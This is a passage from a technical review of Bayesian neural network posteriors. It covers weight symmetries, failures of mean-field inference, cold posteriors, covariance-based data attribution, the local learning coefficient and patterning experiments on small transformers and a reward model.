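Dinh's group studied whether networks generalise better in flat regions of the loss. They proved that every minimum with some curvature has an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp, and that in a network of this kind the region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume, because u can grow without limit while v shrinks. Without a prior, the marginal variances of u and v would be infinite, so any finite value depends partly on the prior.

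The same freedom appears in weight normalisation, a common technique that replaces each weight vector with a length and a separate direction vector. The direction vector's own length has no effect on the network's output, but the curvature for its entries depends on that length.

Scaling does change the penalty from a Gaussian prior, ½(u² + v²), which is 1 for the original network and about 50 for the rescaled one. Even so, training with weight decay may not find the scaling with the smallest penalty. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) proved in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that each network has exactly one such scaling. They computed it for digit classifiers with 392 parameters trained with weight decay, and none of the networks had reached it.

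One remedy is to put all hidden units on a common scale before comparing variances, for example by dividing each unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by that norm. The scale is still a convention, and a different one would change the comparison between layers. Comparing the incoming weights of a single unit is safer, because rescaling the unit multiplies all their data-based variances by the same factor.

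### Directions that only the prior limits

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) extended the argument from single units to whole networks in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They looked at all the directions in which a small change to the weights leaves every training output unchanged. The Laplace approximation gives each of these directions exactly the prior variance, as it does for the weights of dead units.

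In a large network, most directions in weight space can be unconstrained by the training data. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 training outputs, at least 9,000 directions are unconstrained. If the prior variance is 1, the average marginal variance of the weights is at least 0.9, whatever the training examples contain.

Some of this variance is useful. In the three-feature model, for example, the variance of w₃ correctly reflects uncertainty about predictions for new inputs with the third feature. But rescaling a hidden unit never changes any prediction. Both directions have the same variance, so one cannot tell from the variance whether a direction reflects uncertainty about new inputs or only a different way of storing the same function.

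The redundancy also damages predictions, because a Gaussian spreads along straight lines while the equivalent networks lie on a curve. In the one-unit example, that curve is uv = 1. At u = v = 1, small steps that raise u and lower v by the same amount are harmless, and the Laplace approximation gives this direction a variance of 1. A draw one standard deviation along it has u ≈ 1.71 and v ≈ 0.29. Their product is 0.5, so the output for every positive input is half what it should be.

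Linearised Laplace, which treats the output as linear in the weights when making predictions, avoids this error on the training inputs. Roy and colleagues also proposed Laplace diffusion, which takes many small random steps and recalculates the harmless directions after each one, so it moves only in directions that change the function. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single step. The table shows the accuracy of the three versions with the same prior. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

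| Test data | Ordinary draws from the Gaussian | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Ordinary draws were little better than guessing on the first two datasets. They did better on CIFAR-10 only because the researchers used a very narrow prior there. The researchers note that this prior also shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero. In a separate test with a fixed number of weights, ordinary draws did less damage as the training set grew and fewer harmless directions remained.

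Laplace diffusion takes longer to run, and its guarantee no longer holds with the diagonal or block-diagonal curvature that most large networks require. It also repairs predictions without giving each weight a meaningful variance, because equivalent networks share one function but have no single covariance matrix. Some other Bayesian quantities do not have this problem. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the Laplace estimate of a model's total probability of producing the data stays the same under a change of coordinates if one transforms every part of the calculation consistently. But *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still lists the coordinate dependence of Laplace covariances as an open problem.

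### Interchangeable hidden units

Swapping two hidden units, like rescaling, leaves the network's function unchanged. According to *Connecting the Dots* (2024), two weight settings that compute the same function have the same posterior density exactly when they have the same prior density. Under a Gaussian prior, rescaling changes the prior density and therefore the posterior density. Swapping changes neither when all units in a layer have the same prior, as they usually do.

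When the units in each hidden layer are interchangeable, the weights from a given input to the first hidden layer all have the same marginal distribution under the exact posterior. So do all the weights between two hidden layers. Exact marginal variance therefore can't be used to rank the weights within either group.

Networks with tanh activations have a further symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. Under a prior centred on zero, each of these weights has a posterior mean of zero, and so an SNR of zero. In the earlier example of two units with incoming weights of 1 and 3 and local variances of 0.01, sign changes add copies at −1 and −3. The exact variance of each weight becomes 5.01, while the SNRs near a single solution are 10 and 30.

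Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, calculated that a single layer of 128 tanh units has 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ equivalent weight settings. These settings all give the same predictions, so a sampler does not need to visit every one. They showed that a small set of weight settings, with one representative of each function, is enough to reproduce the network's full predictive distribution.

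The variance of an individual weight makes sense only within one trained solution. The Laplace approximation and SWAG are designed to measure this local spread. Wiese and colleagues propose removing the symmetries after a long sampling run by replacing each draw with equivalent weights from a common reference set. Their theory does not cover ReLU networks, which allow infinitely many rescalings, and some weight settings cannot be matched to a unique point in the set. The local variance also leaves out other solutions that compute different functions but fit the data equally well.

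### Fits that land between two solutions

Mean-field inference can settle between two solutions instead of near one. The KL divergence it minimises usually favours a single peak, but Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found that this depends on the distance between peaks. They fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1, and started the fit exactly on one of them. When the two means were less than about 5 apart, the fit moved to the midpoint and became wider than either Gaussian. It settled on one peak only at larger distances.

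If the two peaks are copies of the same network, the extra variance does not reflect any uncertainty about the function. The weights halfway between them may compute a much worse function. Gelberg and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest copy with swapped hidden units shrinks relative to the size of the weights as the layer gets wider. It falls only with the logarithm of the width, so the theorem does not establish how wide a practical network must be before its fits land between copies.

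Their remedy fits an average over all the swapped versions of a Gaussian, so that one version can stay on one peak without a penalty for ignoring the other peaks. Training estimates this average from a few random swaps. On MNIST, the method raised accuracy from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 hidden units, and from 88.38% to 88.41% with 5. The gains are small but larger in the wider network, which is consistent with the theory. The estimate gets noisier in larger networks, where the method should be most useful.

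### Units switched off by training

Variational training can also give a weight a low variance because the weight is useless. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) examined a mean-field network with 50 tanh units that predicted Boston house prices from 13 features. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight had a narrow distribution around zero and all the incoming weights had returned to the prior, so only the other 11 units contributed noticeably to the predictions.

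A switched-off unit's incoming weights thus have the highest variances in the network, which fits the idea that high variance marks an unimportant weight. But its outgoing weight has one of the lowest variances despite being unimportant too, so low variance does not always mark an important weight.

The KL term in the training objective can cause units to be switched off, which leaves their incoming weights at the prior variance. With a standard Gaussian prior, narrowing 13 incoming weights to a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 23.5 nats to the KL term, even if their means stay at zero. Narrowing one outgoing weight to a standard deviation of 0.01 around zero adds about 4.1 nats. Once the outgoing weight is practically zero, the incoming weights have no effect on the output and can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL term. If the unit improves the fit by less than the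 difference of about 19.4 nats, switching it off lowers the objective.

Trippe and Turner tested whether poor optimisation causes mean-field training to switch off units. They generated data from a network with known weights, then started training at those exact weights with small variances. Training still switched off many units, though fewer with more data. The datasets were small enough that a correct posterior would be wide for most outgoing weights rather than concentrated near zero.

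This affects continual-learning methods that protect low-variance weights. Under the penalty in variational continual learning, moving an outgoing weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 from 0 to 0.5 would add 1,250 to the objective. The penalty would therefore make it very hard to bring the unit back into use for a later task, even though the earlier task never needed it. Trippe and Turner also suspect that overpruning helps explain why Blundell's group could delete 98% of a network's weights with so little harm.

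Their remedy was to fix the variances of all the weights, so that training could not shrink those of the outgoing weights. Fixed variances gave better predictions than learned ones on several of the six datasets they tested. On a dataset of yacht measurements, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −0.70 with fixed variances, −1.00 with learned ones and −2.26 with a posterior that also included correlations within each layer. However, this last version could not use the same noise-reducing technique in training. Fixed variances also contain no information about individual weights.

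### Why very wide mean-field networks ignore their data

In a sufficiently wide network, mean-field inference can return all the weights to the prior. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, first proved part of this for networks with one hidden layer. They showed that if the training outputs average zero, the average prediction of the best mean-field fit approaches zero as the width grows. They observed the variances moving towards the prior in experiments but did not prove that this must happen.

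Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, extended the proof to networks of any depth and to the full distribution of predictions. It requires a fixed dataset, Gaussian noise of constant variance, independent standard Gaussian priors and an activation function that is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and does not change too steeply. Tanh qualifies. Each layer's sum is also divided by the square root of the width M, which keeps the prior predictions the same size in wide networks. For one hidden layer, the argument runs as follows:

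1. Setting every weight's distribution to the prior makes the KL term zero and gives an average loss that stays bounded at any width. The best fit must do at least as well, so its KL term stays below some constant C.
2. The KL term includes half the sum of the squared means. That sum is therefore at most 2C, however many units share it.
3. A unit with an odd activation function has an average output of zero if its incoming weights have means of zero. An average prediction other than zero thus needs non-zero means in both layers, and the limited total allows a prediction of at most about C/√M.
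4. As M grows, the fit to the data becomes no better than the prior's. Nothing then offsets the KL term, so it falls to zero, and every weight returns to its prior mean and variance.

The network can still learn a constant offset, such as the average of the training outputs.

The proof is a poor guide to the width at which the average prediction approaches the prior's. If the KL term were 30, for inputs of typical size, the bound on the average prediction would be about 2.8 at a width of 100 and 0.03 at a width of a million. The effect appeared at much smaller widths in an experiment with two training outputs, −1 and 1, where the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's at widths above 1,000.

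The result does not hold in general for ReLU. A ReLU unit has a positive average output that depends on the input even when its weights follow the prior. Giving each of M outgoing weights a mean of 1/√M adds only ½ to the KL term in total but keeps the average prediction the same size at any width. The 2022 paper uses this to construct a dataset that a wide ReLU network does not ignore. On other datasets, some wide ReLU networks moved towards the prior and others did not, but the networks generally fitted the data worse as they got wider.

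The exact posterior of a wide network fits the data, but the variances of individual weights would still mostly reflect the prior. The posterior's KL divergence from the prior stays bounded as the width grows, and the interchangeable units share it equally, so each weight's marginal distribution gets closer to the prior. The information about the function is in the correlations between weights, which a list of marginal variances leaves out.

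One check is to retrain with a different prior variance. If a weight's posterior variance changes in proportion, the data did not determine that variance. This check would catch the incoming weights of a switched-off unit, but it could easily miss the outgoing weight, whose variance is small because of the approximation, not the prior's width.

### Cold posteriors

Many Bayesian neural networks predict better when researchers make the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule requires. They raise its density to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues called this improvement the cold posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020).

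Raising a Gaussian posterior to the power 1/T multiplies every variance by T. The weights keep their ranking, but at T = 0.01 every standard deviation shrinks to a tenth and every SNR is ten times larger. Pruning at a fixed threshold, such as the 0.83 Graves suggested, would then remove far fewer weights.

Researchers can also apply the temperature to the likelihood alone, which is the same as reducing the weight of the KL term in variational training. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) treats both versions as cold posteriors, but the two versions affect the variances differently. The table shows the three-feature model with T = 0.1.

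| Weight | Ordinary posterior | Whole posterior cooled | Likelihood cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| w₂ | 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| w₃ | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Cooling the whole posterior makes w₃ look fairly well determined, although no training example contains its feature. Cooling only the likelihood counts each example ten times, which doesn't change the variance of w₃ but reduces that of w₂ from 1/3 to 1/21 of it.

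Wenzel and colleagues studied an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. The image classifier improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and it still did better at 0.0001 than at 1. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. They found that earlier papers often used low temperatures, sometimes by accident. One used T = 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, because of a programming mistake. With 50,000 examples, that would make every variance about 224 times too small.

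The researchers tested several explanations for the effect. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC on small networks where T = 1 was the correct temperature by construction. Changing the batch size or the prior variance did not remove the effect. But the prior looked unsuitable, because a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. The effect was stronger in larger networks.

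Later studies reached different conclusions about the cause. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the large HMC study described earlier, obtained good results at T = 1 with the same types of network. It attributes the effect mainly to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images, and found no effect without it. Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because the earlier text classifier showed the effect without it.

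*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of three factors alone, namely augmentation, the prior, and curation (keeping only examples with clear labels when building a dataset). *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the conditions that produce it are hard to identify. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proves that the effect occurs only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data. This proof is consistent with the results on wide mean-field networks, and Coker's group suggests that reducing the KL term may work by undoing the excessive pull towards the prior.

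If the temperature T is known, the variances can be partly corrected. For a Gaussian that has been cooled as a whole, dividing each variance by T restores the original value. If only the likelihood was cooled and the weights are independent, subtracting the prior precision, multiplying the rest by T and adding the prior precision back restores the original precision. For w₂, this turns a precision of 21 back into 3. In a real network the correction is only approximate, because cooling can also move the fit to a place with different curvature. The correction also does not determine which temperature is right, because the variances at T = 1 can be misleading too if the prior or the likelihood describes the problem badly.

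## Posterior covariance and the influence of training data

A weight can be called "influential" because it strongly affects the output, which sensitivity measures, or because it moves a lot when the training data change, which posterior covariance measures. In the three-feature model, w₁ strongly affects the output whenever the first feature is on, but deleting any one of its 98 examples hardly changes w₁.

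### The covariance identity

Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on training example i, meaning the negative log-likelihood of its label. Raising the example's weight in the training loss from 1 to 1 + ε multiplies the posterior density by exp(−εℓᵢ), apart from a constant. Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as a single weight, an output or the loss on another example. Its new posterior mean is

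E_ε[φ] = E[φ exp(−εℓᵢ)] / E[exp(−εℓᵢ)]

where the averages on the right use the original posterior. At ε = 0, the numerator equals E[φ] and changes at the rate −E[φℓᵢ]. The denominator equals 1 and changes at the rate −E[ℓᵢ]. The quotient rule then gives

dE_ε[φ]/dε = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

Giving a training example more weight makes parameter settings where its loss is high less probable. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, the posterior mean of φ falls. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trace the formula to Gustafson (1996). Using the formula requires no retraining, because one set of posterior draws is enough to estimate the effect of every example on every quantity. Deleting an example corresponds to ε = −1, so the first-order estimate of the change in the mean of φ is +Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

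*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses these covariances to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary from one dataset to another, even when the model is wrong. For independent examples, that variance is roughly the sum of the squared influences. Suppose the noise in the three-feature example has a variance of 4, but the model assumes 1. The posterior variance of w₁ is still 0.01, but the sum of squared influences is about 0.04, close to the correct value.

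### How far a deleted example moves a weight

For a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix Σ, the identity implies that deleting example i moves the mean of the weights by about

Σ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss at the posterior mean. If the weights are independent, each one moves by its variance times its own gradient. Among weights with equal gradients, the one with the highest variance therefore moves most.

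The three-feature model shows how good the estimate is. Let r be an example's label minus the model's prediction. The table gives the change in each weight when one example with that weight's feature on is deleted or added.

| Weight | Posterior variance | Deletion, exact | Deletion, estimated | Addition, exact | Addition, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1/99 | −r/98 | −r/99 | r/100 | r/99 |
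| w₂ | 1/3 | −r/2 | −r/3 | r/4 | r/3 |
| w₃ | 1 | No example to delete | No example to delete | r/2 | r |

The estimate is too small because deleting an example also lowers the precision. It is a third too small for w₂, whose precision falls from 3 to 2, but only about 1% too small for w₁, whose precision falls from 99 to 98.

Variance alone does not determine how far a weight moves when an example is deleted. If the two labels for the second feature are 2 and 4, the posterior mean of w₂ is 2. Deleting the example labelled 4 moves the mean to 1, but deleting the one labelled 2 leaves it at 2, because the model already predicts that label exactly. No deletion moves w₃, although it has the largest variance. A high variance means that a surprising example could move the weight a long way if the model's output for that example is sensitive to the weight.

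The effect of deleting a training example also depends on correlations between weights. When two features are always on together, each weight has a marginal variance of about 0.50, which on its own would suggest that the weight moves by −r/2 after a deletion. Each weight actually moves by −r/195. The full formula gives −r/197 because it includes the negative covariance between the weights, which cancels almost all of the variance. A mean-field approximation, with a variance of 1/99 for each weight, would give −r/99, about twice the true movement.

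### The memory-perturbation equation

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, extended this calculation to the approximate posteriors that training algorithms maintain. Each example contributes one factor to the posterior, so dividing by that factor removes the example. For Gaussians, the division becomes a subtraction from the precision matrix and from the product of precision and mean. The memory-perturbation equation applies the same subtraction at any point in training. For a group of examples M, and with a step size of 1, the mean of the weights changes by

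(precision matrix without M)⁻¹ × E[sum of ∇ℓⱼ over M]

This is exact for linear regression. To save computation, Nickl and colleagues usually keep the current precision matrix, which gives the estimate Σ∇ℓ for a single example. With a Laplace approximation, the equation also gives the classical influence function, the inverse Hessian times the gradient.

The equation also indicates which examples matter most. Deleting an example changes the network's output for that example by approximately

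predictive variance × (prediction − label)

An example therefore has a large effect on its own prediction if the network fits it badly and is uncertain about it. Even a badly fitted example has little effect if many similar examples determine the same output.

Nickl and colleagues checked the estimates by deleting examples and retraining. They used three datasets, each with a different network, and took the predictive variances from a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation. Ranking the examples by estimated effect gave roughly the same order as ranking them by true effect. Most examples had almost no effect, and the few with large effects often looked mislabelled or ambiguous. They also removed whole classes from Fashion-MNIST and retrained two kinds of network. The estimated loss on the missing class correlated well with the retrained network's test loss. Removing shirts or pullovers did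 the most harm, and removing bags or trousers did the least.

Adding the estimated change to every output gives an approximate leave-one-out loss, the average loss on examples that the network has not seen. It closely followed the test loss as the researchers varied the strength of weight decay, and also during training when the optimiser maintained a variance for every weight, as IVON does, including for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For ordinary training, variances from a diagonal Gauss-Newton matrix worked badly. Kronecker-factored curvature did better, but not as well as the optimiser's own diagonal variances. How an algorithm obtains its variances can thus matter more than whether it includes correlations. These comparisons used only test losses, so they are weaker evidence about individual examples than the deletion experiments.

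### Bayesian influence functions

The classical influence function requires the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist if some directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate the covariance from samples instead. They draw the samples with Langevin dynamics from a local posterior around the trained weights w*:

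p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

L is the average training loss. The factor nβ sets how much the data count, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly the samples stay near w*. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start several chains at the trained weights.
2. Take Langevin steps with small batches, adding the pull towards w*.
3. Compute the loss of every training example and every query example at each draw.
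4. Take the covariance of each pair of losses across the draws and reverse its sign.

A negative result means giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query. If the local posterior is Gaussian, the leading term is the usual damped influence function, which adds γ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. The sampled covariance also contains higher-order terms.

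Kreer and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 of about 2 million weights, using four chains of 100 draws. They retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on the 10,000 test images. They repeated the whole experiment five times. They compared the method with EK-FAC, a refined version of Kronecker-factored influence; TRAK, which compares compressed gradients; and plain gradient similarity.

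The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with little training data and slightly worse with more. Both consistently beat the other two, although TRAK might have improved if it had averaged over several trained networks, as its design intends. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network. All the methods' scores also varied substantially between repetitions, rising and falling together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss part of the effect of individual examples.

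The method did worse on a language model. After fine-tuning the 14-million-weight Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts, the researchers obtained these scores:

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, but it was still lower than the score for gradient similarity, which uses no curvature or covariance. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor sampling.

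For Pythia-2.8B, the losses on related words, such as "She" and "elle" or "3" and "three", move together across the draws. These examples are plausible but were not confirmed by retraining. In a comparison of speed only, with 18 queries and 400 training sequences, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models tested.

A raw covariance can be large just because one example's loss varies a lot. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives a correlation, which Kreer and colleagues use for their word comparisons. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also uses correlations, to compare original and rewritten training responses. It computes the correlations for both versions from the same weight draws and warns against comparing scores from different points in training, because the local posterior changes too.

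Deleting an example can also increase uncertainty without moving the mean. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores training data by how much epistemic uncertainty removing them would add. In the three-feature model, deleting either example for the second feature raises the variance of w₂ from 1/3 to 1/2, even if the prediction stays the same.

### Functional variance

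If φ is the loss on example i itself, the covariance in the identity becomes a variance, so deleting the example raises its expected loss by about Var(ℓᵢ), the variance of its log-likelihood under the posterior. The average of this variance over all training examples is the functional variance, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in singular learning theory. This branch of statistics studies models in which different weight settings can give the same function.

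In the three-feature model, if an example's label differs from the prediction by 1, its log-likelihood has a variance of about 0.01 when the first feature is on and 0.39 when the second is on. The third weight contributes nothing to the functional variance, because no training loss depends on it. Interchangeable hidden units don't inflate the functional variance either, since swapping them leaves every loss unchanged.

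Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) uses the functional variance to estimate the loss on new data. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) gives it as

WAIC = training loss + (1/n) Σᵢ Var(ℓᵢ)

The training loss in this criterion is that of the averaged Bayesian prediction. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), Watanabe showed that the criterion agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation in large samples. This agreement is plausible if we interpret the variance as the effect of deleting a data point.

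In a regular model, where the data determine every weight and the model can represent the true distribution, the functional variance approaches d/n for d weights and n examples. The expected gap between training and test loss is also d/n, which is 0.02 for 1,000 weights and 50,000 examples. Neural networks are not regular, and *Dead Directions* (2026) describes how a quantity called the singular fluctuation replaces d/2 when the formula is written as (2/n)(d/2).

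### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a trained network as a whole. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of a network's complexity. The definition uses the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of its loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

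A single weight with loss w² can move by √ε in either direction while the loss stays within ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the weight can move further, by ε^¼, and λ is ¼. If the loss does not depend on the weight, λ is 0. Two weights whose loss is the square of their sum have a combined λ of ½, because they can move by equal amounts in opposite directions without changing the loss. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2.

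The usual estimate is the average rise in loss across draws from the local posterior:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that for a quadratic loss this is half of what MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters. An equivalent form uses the marginal variances σᵢ² of the local posterior:

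λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ (1 − γσᵢ²)

A weight adds ½ if the data have removed nearly all of the variance allowed by the localisation, and nothing if they have removed none. In the three-feature model with γ = 1, the weights add 0.49, 0.33 and 0, or about 0.83 in total. With the two paired features, each weight adds about 0.25. The total of about ½ is correct for one constrained direction, but neither weight's variance identifies that direction.

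If two solutions have the same training loss, the posterior also favours the one with the lower coefficient λ. When their coefficients differ by 1, it favours that solution by a factor of roughly n, leaving aside slower-changing terms.

### Susceptibilities of model components

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use posterior covariances to study parts of a language model. They vary the weights of one component C, hold all other weights fixed, and take φ_C to be the resulting rise in the overall loss. The component's susceptibility to a token y in a context x is

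χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. It estimates, up to a constant, how the average rise in loss would change if training gave the token more weight. This average is closely related to the component's local learning coefficient. After subtracting each component's average, a negative value means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

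Their model had 3 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They ran four Langevin chains of 100 draws for each head and computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers.

The first pattern was common to all heads and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four independently trained models. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. A third pattern was related less clearly to matching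 brackets.

Earlier ablation experiments, which switched off heads one at a time, had identified the induction circuit, so they provide an independent check on the grouping. But a head's susceptibility to a token had almost no correlation with the change in that token's loss when the head was switched off, so susceptibility cannot replace ablation as a measure of what a head does for a particular token.

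*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M and clustered 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities. The clusters included sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that half of the clusters found in this model matched features that a different interpretability method had found in Pythia-70M. This agreement makes the clusters more credible, but does not show that changing the data would change the model as predicted.

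### Testing susceptibilities by retraining

Wang and Murfet tested this directly with patterning, a method that reverses the calculation by starting with a desired change in the model and calculating which training data to give more or less weight. Using the same small language model, they selected the tokens that the second pattern linked to the induction circuit. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting.

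The induction circuit hardly formed with a factor of 0, and it formed earlier and more strongly with a factor of 2 or 4. Ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a factor of 4 often had three. The experiment confirms that the method found data the circuit depends on. However, repeated sequences are an obvious candidate for such data, so the experiment does not show that the covariances were needed to find them.

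In a second experiment, small transformers learned to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks the nesting, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. Test sequences with equal numbers of each but incorrect nesting reveal which rule a model has learned, since only the nesting rule rejects them.

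Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise the local learning coefficient of one solution more than the other. They then trained 100 models on the original data and on each of two modified datasets.

| Added training examples | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost correctly nested | Favour counting | 0.004 |
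| Almost equal in number | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and the first made all 100 models learn the counting rule. But the explanation held only for the first dataset, where the coefficient rose for nesting models and hardly changed for counting models. The second dataset, which was meant to raise the coefficient of counting models, lowered it for both kinds, and more for nesting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a first-order estimate.

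Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones, but reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers to correct ones. The researchers trained theirs from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They calculated how each pair affected the expected loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. The correct answer is the longer or more formatted one in the Easy part and the plainer one in the Hard part. They weighted the training pairs to try to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.

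The table shows accuracy after retraining, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Original weights | Patterned weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gain of 14.2 points on Hard is comparable to the best published result for a rival method, 13.2 points on a different model. A simpler scheme that weighted pairs by answer length alone did far worse, so the covariances contained information beyond length. But the researchers chose the strength and direction of the change by trying several on the same benchmarks, which favours their method. The improvement on Hard was also uneven, at 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

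The largest side effect was a 44-point drop in Easy accuracy on safe requests, which the model should answer instead of refusing. The researchers traced the drop largely to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause by changing how these pairs were used in training. The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they reflect properties of the data as well as of one network.

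### The sampler and the local posterior

All these sampling estimates depend on γ and nβ. In a direction that the data don't constrain, the local posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√γ, so the researcher sets it by choosing γ. Baker and colleagues used a γ of 300, which gives 0.058, and Kreer and colleagues used 50,000 for their fine-tuned language model, which gives 0.0045. Their values of nβ ranged from 10 to 2,000 across experiments. When nβ is far below the number of training examples, the data count for much less than in the ordinary posterior, which is the opposite of a cold posterior.

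*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler settings for a single trained model, and the estimated learning coefficient changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. A difference between two published coefficients may therefore come entirely from the settings. Kreer and colleagues found their influence scores stable on CIFAR-10 as long as the sampled losses had settled, but in the language model the scores were sensitive to the sampler settings. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids Langevin sampling by estimating the volume around the trained weights directly, which takes fewer samples.

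Localisation also brings back the problem of rescaled hidden units. Under the exact posterior, covariances between losses depend only on the functions that the weight settings compute, but the pull towards w* treats all weights alike, whatever their scale. With γ = 300 and the data at full strength, the linear approximation gives the product uv a variance of 0.004 in the earlier one-unit network with u = v = 1. In its rescaled copy with u = 10 and v = 0.1, the variance is 0.0097, so the same new example would seem to have 2.4 times as much influence on the copy.

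Ji and colleagues examined how far the samples move in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. With standard localisation, the samples changed each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions, so they no longer describe the trained model. Localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions left only the prior, which means those samples contain almost no information from the data.

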